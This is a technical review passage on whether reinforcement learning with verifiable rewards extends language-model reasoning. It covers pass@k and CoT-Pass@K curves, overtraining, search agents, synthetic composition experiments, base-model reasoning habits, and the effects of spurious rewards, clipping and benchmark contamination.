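*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If a base model gets the right answer in 1% of attempts but reasons correctly in only 0.1%, its pass@128 is 72% and its CoT-Pass@128 is 12%. Wen and colleagues report that, by this metric, reinforcement learning does extend what models can solve in mathematics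 and programming. They also argue that rewarding only answers encourages correct reasoning, because correct reasoning is more likely to produce a right answer.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) supports the concern about guessing. The benefit of reinforcement learning on AIME25 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 points at k = 128, which its developers attribute to the small range of possible answers. On a programming benchmark, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests, the benefit was still 5 points at k = 128.

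Guessing can't explain all the crossings, though. Yue and colleagues found them in programming too. When they removed the AIME24 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 behaved in much the same way. They also checked solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the rarely solved problems they examined. CoT-Pass@K measures reasoning better where answers are easy to guess, but it needs a reliable judge of the reasoning, and the judge's error rate can matter over hundreds of attempts even if it hardly matters for one.

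### Training for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls, but they blame overtraining. Their argument starts from how quickly pass@k stops responding to further improvement on a problem:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to $p$, the probability that a single sample is correct, is about 198 when $p$ is 0.001, 20 when $p$ is 0.01, and practically zero when $p$ is 1/8. Training on a problem that the model already solves fairly often therefore barely raises pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model prefers.

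In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it already solved almost every time. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on the held-out benchmarks Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The longer runs of Yue and colleagues show a similar late decline.

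This is good evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. It doesn't fully explain the loss, because training on easy problems can make hard ones less solvable only by changing parameters the model uses for both.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also looked for gains hidden by the falling average. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of their held-out problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

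Many of the gains could be due to chance. Of the 38, 21 rested on a single success in 256 attempts, which an unchanged model could easily produce if sampled again. Only three had five or more successes, enough to make an unchanged success rate unlikely. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues note that half of the 265 problems became solvable at some checkpoint, but that count includes any problem solved by luck in one of six rounds of sampling. Some of the gains are probably real, but the evidence is strong for only a few.

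Their run that trained only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 using only a reward of −1 for failures. Penalising a common mistake can do this by making correct approaches more likely. Suppose the model follows one wrong approach 90% of the time, other wrong approaches 9.9% of the time, and a correct one 0.1% of the time. If training lowers the first to 50% and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion, the correct approach rises to 0.5%, which raises pass@256 from 23% to 72%.

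The more likely wrong approaches gain more probability, as the earlier analysis showed, but they also appear more often in later attempts, where training pushes them down. The method works less well if the model spreads its mistakes over thousands of approaches, because penalizing eight failures then frees very little probability. It also benefits from the many problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts but failed in all eight training attempts, since a modest increase in a small success rate is enough for those.

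A gentler version, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with few successes and none to those with four or more successes in eight attempts. On three benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points and kept pass@256 at or slightly above the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. These are single runs of one model, but they show that single-attempt accuracy can improve without reducing coverage.

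### Using a search tool

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent with a search tool gets new information while it works, and the result of one search can determine what it should look for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do on such tasks.

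Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of searching. Varying T separates the benefit of more searches from that of more attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either GRPO or supervised learning on expert solutions, and tested it on 100 problems of each type. With 64 attempts and five rounds, GRPO had these effects:

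| Type of problem | Base model solved | GRPO model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model overtook it as k grew, the reverse of the usual crossing. The net gain was only four problems, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search task gives ten gained and two lost, which would occur about 4% of the time, though this doesn't allow for differences between training runs. On the mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, three changed in each direction, leaving no net effect.

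Zhai and colleagues write that the base model couldn't solve the new problems in any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts can't show that. Their own analysis suggests a milder conclusion. Neither model benefited from searching beyond about two rounds, so GRPO hadn't taught the agent to build longer chains of searches. The researchers think it made the agent favour the search strategies it already had that more often led to correct answers.

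The comparison with supervised learning is firmer. On the dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine problems that the supervised model didn't, while the supervised model solved only one that the GRPO model didn't. In 64 attempts at a problem, the base model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the GRPO model 46 and the supervised model 15. Supervised training on 200 expert solutions narrowed coverage here but broadened it in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, so the effect evidently depends on which demonstrations are used.

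### Small models and short runs

The crossing still appears in new experiments, though the effect is often small. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that the curves of two small Qwen models converged after reward training, with pass@256 unchanged or slightly lower. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. After GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems and newly solved 5.4%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, average pass@256 fell from 60.8% to 59.4%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

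Their programming result is much less uncertain. On a set of basic Python problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% but lowered pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. Kim and colleagues reduced the drop in pass@256 by changing how the update works. Every few steps, they move the parameters a short distance in the direction that most worsens the training objective, calculate the update there, and apply it to the original parameters. This favours solutions that still work when the parameters change a little. It brought pass@256 in programming back up to 89.6% but lowered pass@1 by about two points.

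Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Several of the training runs for these comparisons were short, such as the 140 steps of Chen, Zheng and colleagues or the 450 of Yue and colleagues. Companies rarely release the base models behind their largest reasoning systems, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them. A larger model could show larger or smaller gains. It would succeed more often at the start, giving training more correct answers to reward, but if it could already solve nearly all of a benchmark within 256 attempts, few problems would be left on which a gain could appear.

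## Controlled training: when new skills appear

Researchers can't tell whether reward training taught a model something new unless they know what it had already learned. Public base models learned from huge collections of text that outsiders can't inspect. If such a model starts solving a kind of puzzle after reward training, its pretraining text may have contained thousands of solutions to similar puzzles. Several groups therefore create the training data themselves, leave out certain skills, and test whether reward training can produce them.

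### Word problems of known difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on artificial word problems. A program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another through basic arithmetic, then turns it into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A zoo might have 3 lions, 2 more elephants than lions, and twice as many monkeys as elephants. Finding the number of monkeys takes two operations, and problems that take more operations count as harder. A solution counts as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate quantity are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

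The models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, they solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems, using a different range of difficulty in each run.

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. It raised pass@128 by as much as 42% across that range and the harder range. When the training problems were already familiar, or had 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every run improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", where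 the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

They think this explains why pass@k often fails to rise on public benchmarks, which pretraining has already covered well. The result for familiar problems was almost inevitable, because pass@128 was already near 100% and had almost no room to rise. But their explanation can't be complete, because the olympiad problems on which Yue and colleagues trained their model seem to have met both conditions, and the model's pass@256 still fell. The artificial problems may be more favourable because the hard ones use exactly the same operations as the easy ones, so practice carries over.

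### How much pretraining is enough

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school stories in the pretraining data. The zoo stories in that data had up to 20 operations, but the school stories had only two. Reward training then used equal numbers of both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn to solve the harder school stories. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

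The 1% figure probably isn't a general threshold, because the content of the rare examples matters as well as their share. The 1% amounts to about 100 million tokens of very simple school problems, which is a large amount of training data. In a separate experiment, school stories made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of difficulty, and reward training on zoo stories alone carried over substantially to the school stories.

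Mid-training is further next-token training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, usually on narrower data. Zhang and colleagues used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations and divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and GRPO. They counted six attempts at one problem as about the same computation as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Mid-training probably made useful methods common enough for GRPO to reward.

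Once compute budgets reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, though using a fifth of the budget for mid-training still gave the best pass@1. Mid-training therefore seems to reduce the computation needed for discovery, but it wasn't essential in these experiments.

### Putting two functions together

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied composition with functions that change strings of letters. Suppose $f$ reverses a string and $g$ adds an x to the end. A model that has learned both can turn "cat" into "tac" or "catx". To predict $g(f(\text{cat}))$, it must also work from the inside out, applying $f$ to get "tac" and then applying $g$ to that result to get "tacx". Applying the functions in the wrong order gives "xtac".

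The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training. Rewarding it on single functions then made it better at those but didn't teach it to combine them. It learned to combine functions when rewarded on simple combinations, and could then solve unseen combinations, including some with more than two functions. This ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

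The habit of working from the inside out could alone explain why practice with two functions helps with longer chains. Suppose the model applies any function correctly 90% of the time but works from the inside out in only 5% of attempts. It then solves about 4% of two-function problems and 3% of five-function ones. If reward on the two-function problems leads it to work from the inside out every time, these rates rise to 81% and 59%, although the model has never practised on five functions.

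*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* proposes that next-token training falls short because recorded solutions nearly always pair each skill with the same cue for using it, so the model doesn't learn to separate the two. The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning are more varied.

Other experiments also found that training on separate skills often doesn't teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the models nearly always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills didn't carry over to combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills. It recommends training on tasks with several dependent steps,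 such as tool use in which one call determines the next.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited benefit from rewarding combined tasks. Its model could do certain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reward on chains of three to five such calculations improved the model's performance only if its supervised training had included chains of two. The paper notes that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of just two functions, which a model is more likely to complete by chance.

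### Parts before combinations

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, separated two skills that a model needs to answer questions about people: recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. A question that needs both might ask for the occupation of a chief editor's business partner. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall the business partner from training. The researchers invented thousands of biographies so that no answer could have appeared in pretraining.

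They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B supervised training on either the two separate skills or the combined questions. These were its scores on combined questions before any reward training, in percent:

| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

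Reward training on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the separate skills, including on unfamiliar relations, but barely improved the model that had started with combined questions. Models that had learned only one of the skills didn't generalise well either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward training creates new combinations of skills when a model has already learned the separate skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model already does.

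The comparison with models that lacked a skill supports the view that both parts are needed. But the successful model started out already answering between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly. At a success rate of 24%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct answer 89% of the time. The model trained on combined questions may also have improved little because it already answered most of its training questions correctly, which left few groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

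### Which solution shapes come first

Having the parts doesn't make every combination equally easy to learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target, using each number once. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct when a model used division as the last operation, in percent:

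| Shape | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (9 + 3) ÷ (6 − 2) = 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Left-heavy | (7 × 4 − 8) ÷ 5 = 4 | 77 | 83 |
| Right-heavy | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 | 61 | 80 |

All three examples use three operations. The models generally mastered balanced expressions first and right-heavy ones last. Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy expressions are hard because the model must write "8 ÷" before producing the complicated part that makes this a good start.

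Standard puzzle generators produce far more additions than divisions, so the researchers chose the shape first and found numbers to fit it. This kept common shapes from having an advantage during reward training. Supervised training led to a different order of learning, so the order doesn't depend on the puzzles alone. But nobody outside the developer knows how often each shape appeared in Qwen's pretraining data, and that frequency could also have affected the order.

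Park and colleagues also removed every puzzle of the form A ÷ B + C, and all its four-number extensions, from the training set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve those puzzles, starting with the three-number form. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it rarely used them on puzzles they would solve, even with far more attempts. So the model mainly learned from reward when to use the form.

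### When success points to the right steps

A reward for the final answer can teach correct intermediate steps only if those steps make success more likely. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already has every basic operation and only needs to learn which one to use at each step. For an operation $a$ at step $s$, they define the task-advantage ratio

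$$\rho_{s,a} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid a\text{ chosen at step }s)}{P(\text{success}\mid a\text{ not chosen at step }s)}.$$

The expected update makes the operation more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the ratio for the right operation stays above 1 by a fixed margin at every step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. The ratio keeps this margin when the model can sometimes recover from a mistake. For example, if every mistake halves the chance of success, the ratio for the right operation is at least 2, however long the solution is.

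This count leaves out the attempts needed to find each success, because the analysis keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and every mistake halves the chance of success. About one attempt in 315 succeeds. If any mistake makes the attempt fail, only about one in a million succeeds, so training would take a huge number of attempts even if it needed few updates.

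Frequent success doesn't guarantee learning either. In the parity problem, the model must work out whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so rewards are frequent but give almost no information about which bits to select. With 20 bits and random initial choices, the ratio for a correct choice is only about 1.000002.

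A poor starting policy can also push the ratio to the wrong side of 1. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after prompt 1. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ each time, starting with 1 leads to success with probability $p$, and starting with 2 leads to success with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for 1 is therefore

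$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which exceeds 1 only when $p > 1/3$. A model that starts above this threshold learns to succeed every time. One that starts below it settles on "2, 2" and succeeds half the time. At $p = 0.3$, the model writes the perfect answer in 9% of attempts, so rarity isn't the problem. The starting policy selects a worse behaviour even though the better one is easy to find.

The trap depends on the model choosing each digit independently. A language model could learn that 1 should follow 1, and starting with 1 would then be the better choice. The example shows that such traps can exist, but it's poor evidence that they are common in language models.

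### Problems with no initial successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested ways to start learning on problems that the base model never solves. They used DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some of the problems are based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for the game and new families of puzzles, so the base model couldn't have seen solutions in that form. One family asks for a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours.

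Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero on this family. If that covers all 100 test problems, it means 12,800 failures, so the average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. A program passing six tests out of ten earned more than one passing three, so GRPO could compare failed attempts. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no programs passing every test.
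2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The long plateau probably contained useful successes, since each step used 768 attempts and even a 0.5% success rate would give about four correct programs per step. Still, the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the whole family, and it is hard to describe that change as making an existing solution more common.

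On a harder *Manufactoria* family, the method raised the share of passed tests a little, but no program ever passed them all. Practice on easier families could replace the partial rewards, but only if those families were related to the target problems. Practice at recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target problems, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

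Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it on six skills separately, such as handling gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60–70% of problems in several new combinations of these skills, compared with almost none before training. This is an exception to the finding that practising skills separately doesn't teach a model to combine them. The researchers suggest that simulation code can be joined in modules, whereas mathematical skills often need a new strategy to connect them. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as using a starting position from which the ball's path repeats perfectly.

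### Does composing known parts count as discovery?

Combining known skills should count as discovery if the starting policy could not have produced the combination in a realistic number of attempts, even when every part is familiar. A sceptic can argue that a model which knows $f$ and $g$ already contains $g(f(x))$, and that reward only elicits it. But by that standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem from known lemmas would not have discovered anything either.

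Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, come close to testing this directly. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew its pretraining distribution and could check every step it wrote. With only a pass/fail reward on the final answer, the model learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, so collecting the starting model's rare successes was not enough to match reinforcement learning.

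On this evidence, the starting policy limits discovery mainly through the parts it supplies and how easily the model can begin to combine them. The model doesn't have to be able to produce the complete solution in advance, but the school stories and the harder *Manufactoria* family show that the starting policy still limits discovery.

It's less clear how far this applies outside artificial tasks. Nobody can list all the parts of a research proof or check whether a large model has learned each one. Most of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' models were far smaller. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence at a larger scale. It joined ordinary mathematics problems so that solving one requires the answer to the one before. Adding joined pairs to reward training raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter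 model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These scores are averages over eight attempts, and the models trained without pairs already solved many of the chains, so the gains could come from more reliable use of an existing skill.

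## Swapping the base model: which habits reward amplifies

Keeping the reward fixed and changing the model also shows how much the starting policy matters. Several groups did this in 2025, and the same training gave very different results with different models.

### Four reasoning habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models started with similarly low accuracy and were trained for 250 steps of Proximal Policy Optimization, with four attempts at each puzzle. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and solve more puzzles. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama finished at about 30%.

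The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four habits far more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed them more often than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

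Verification and backtracking help in Countdown because they let a model make several guesses in one response. If each guess is right 5% of the time, a response that checks each guess and makes up to 12 succeeds 46% of the time, so training has many more successes to reward than if each response made only one guess.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the habits within one model. They briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model they had asked to display particular habits, and then repeated the reward training. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen, even if every example reached a wrong answer. Examples with an empty reasoning section, or one full of placeholder text, left it at about 30–35%.

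When Llama had learned all four habits from the examples, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those last two habits persisted when the examples paired each only with backtracking. Whether a habit lasted therefore depended on which other habits the starting policy had, as well as on the reward.

The wrong-answer result shows that Llama didn't need correct solutions to copy. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the habits, because those examples, unlike the placeholder text, also showed what a sensible Countdown attempt looks like. In an experiment that controls for this better, Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, then used a Qwen model to rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from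 one set or the other. After reward training, the model trained on pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference, at least in Countdown, where searching helps. Other tasks may need different habits. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same classification to several base models, but replaced backward chaining, which wasn't relevant to its task, with enumerating cases.

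### Self-correction before reward training

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. During training, the model began to interrupt itself with words such as "wait" and reconsider its approach, which became known as its "aha moment". Many readers took this as a sign that reward alone had created self-correction.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. It already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in a fair number of answers. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Reward training therefore made an existing habit more frequent, though counting such words can't show whether the model also became better at finding its mistakes.

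The question was still open in 2026. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through pretraining and mid-training, and through reinforcement learning on base models that already use it and ones that don't. It finds that one widely cited example of "wait a moment" emerging during training was an isolated case. It also cites a report that self-verification emerged during reward training at the trillion-parameter scale, but notes that the report doesn't say how often the base model itself used such words. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether training created the habit or made an existing one more frequent.

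### Which solution format wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on public data, so they knew what the models had been trained on. Besides general mathematical text, the data included up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to school word problems and tracked which format the models used.

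Nearly every model settled on a single format, usually within one pass through the problems:

| Model and solution formats in pretraining | Format that won | Most accurate format at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| 150M, all three | TinyGSM code | yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | no |
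| 1B, all three | ordinary language | no |

The most accurate format usually came to dominate, even when it began as the less common one. In the second row, the model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet the TinyGSM style became the main one. The third model began with similar proportions, but the less accurate format came to dominate and overall accuracy fell. The earlier theory can't explain this, because a table with fixed rewards would eventually favour the more accurate format. Zhao and colleagues simply call it a failure of reinforcement learning.

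In the last row, ordinary language was the least common format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. A format that starts out less accurate can still become dominant if training improves it faster, so starting accuracy doesn't always predict which format will dominate.

Reward training can select one option over another even when both earn the same reward. In the clearest example, a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM solutions used both single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of its code, then settled on one kind during reward training. This choice has no effect on the answer, so the reward can't have favoured it directly.

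Raising the KL penalty tenfold preserved some answers in ordinary language. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable instead of declining late in training. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, however, a KL penalty lowered pass@128. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, shifted the formats only slightly and gave lower accuracy.

Besides the gains from choosing a format, practice on school problems raised the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on harder ones. A model that had learned only the TinyGSM format went from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and one that had also been trained on OpenMathInstruct2 went from 33.4% to 43.6%. Both gained from the same practice, but their different pretraining affected the final scores far more.

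### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even a useless reward can improve a model, as might be expected if the starting policy supplies most of what training amplifies. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
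|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the base model favoured | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

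Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then predicts its output, because it cannot run the code. The table shows how often models did this on MATH-500 before training, and what happened when the researchers forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

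| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing Python, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

(For the first model's accuracy without code, the paper also gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with its overall score.)

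The same reward can strengthen a habit in one base model and weaken it in another. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code to 95.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons badly in code, used it less under several of the rewards, and almost all of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language.

Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. If training had changed how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code, but not its accuracy with or without code, the score would have risen by about 10 points instead of 21. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also suppressed bad habits such as repetition.

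Much of the gain was also available without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, reports that the model scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one. The 49.4% starting score therefore understates what the base model could do, and part of each gain in the first table may just make up for an unsuitable prompt.

### How a random reward can push in one direction

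A random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so updates that raise a response's probability and updates that lower it should cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy, prevents this.

Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above what it was when the model sampled the token, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. The reverse is true once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. On average, then, clipping pushes a token's probability back toward its original value when it has moved past the limit in either direction.

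A token with a probability of 50% can move above 60% or below 40%, so the correction works in both directions. A token at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit matters and the correction is always upwards. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does confidently. This helps if the confident behaviour is good, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code reasoning, and otherwise does nothing useful.

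When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance. In 2025 they hypothesized that clipping had produced the gains by strengthening the policy's confident choices. The abstract of their February 2026 revision presents this as the explanation and adds that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. The two accounts overlap, since strengthening confident choices also reduces variety.

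### Memorised answers

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The newer Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorisation.

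The researchers then generated 5-step and 10-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its average reward was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. They accept the clipping mechanism but apply it to this recall. On their account, clipping strengthens the tokens of a memorised answer because those tokens have high probabilities, whereas a typical token in the 10-step arithmetic has a probability closer to 50%.

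Contamination is well established, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that it caused the whole effect. Besides being new, the test problems differ from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers and a reward for correctness that was a sliding scale instead of 0 or 1. Code reasoning might help with competition problems but not with these. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar questions, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But it stops using code when they reword the story, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues found Python in some of its answers to incomplete questions. The model may have learned to reason in code from the solutions it memorised, which would make contamination and code reasoning hard to separate as explanations.

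Tests on newer problems are more informative. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that rewards for something other than correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that the model answers correctly only after training as leaked, and we can't use that rule alone to tell a memorised answer from one reached by a method that training made more common.

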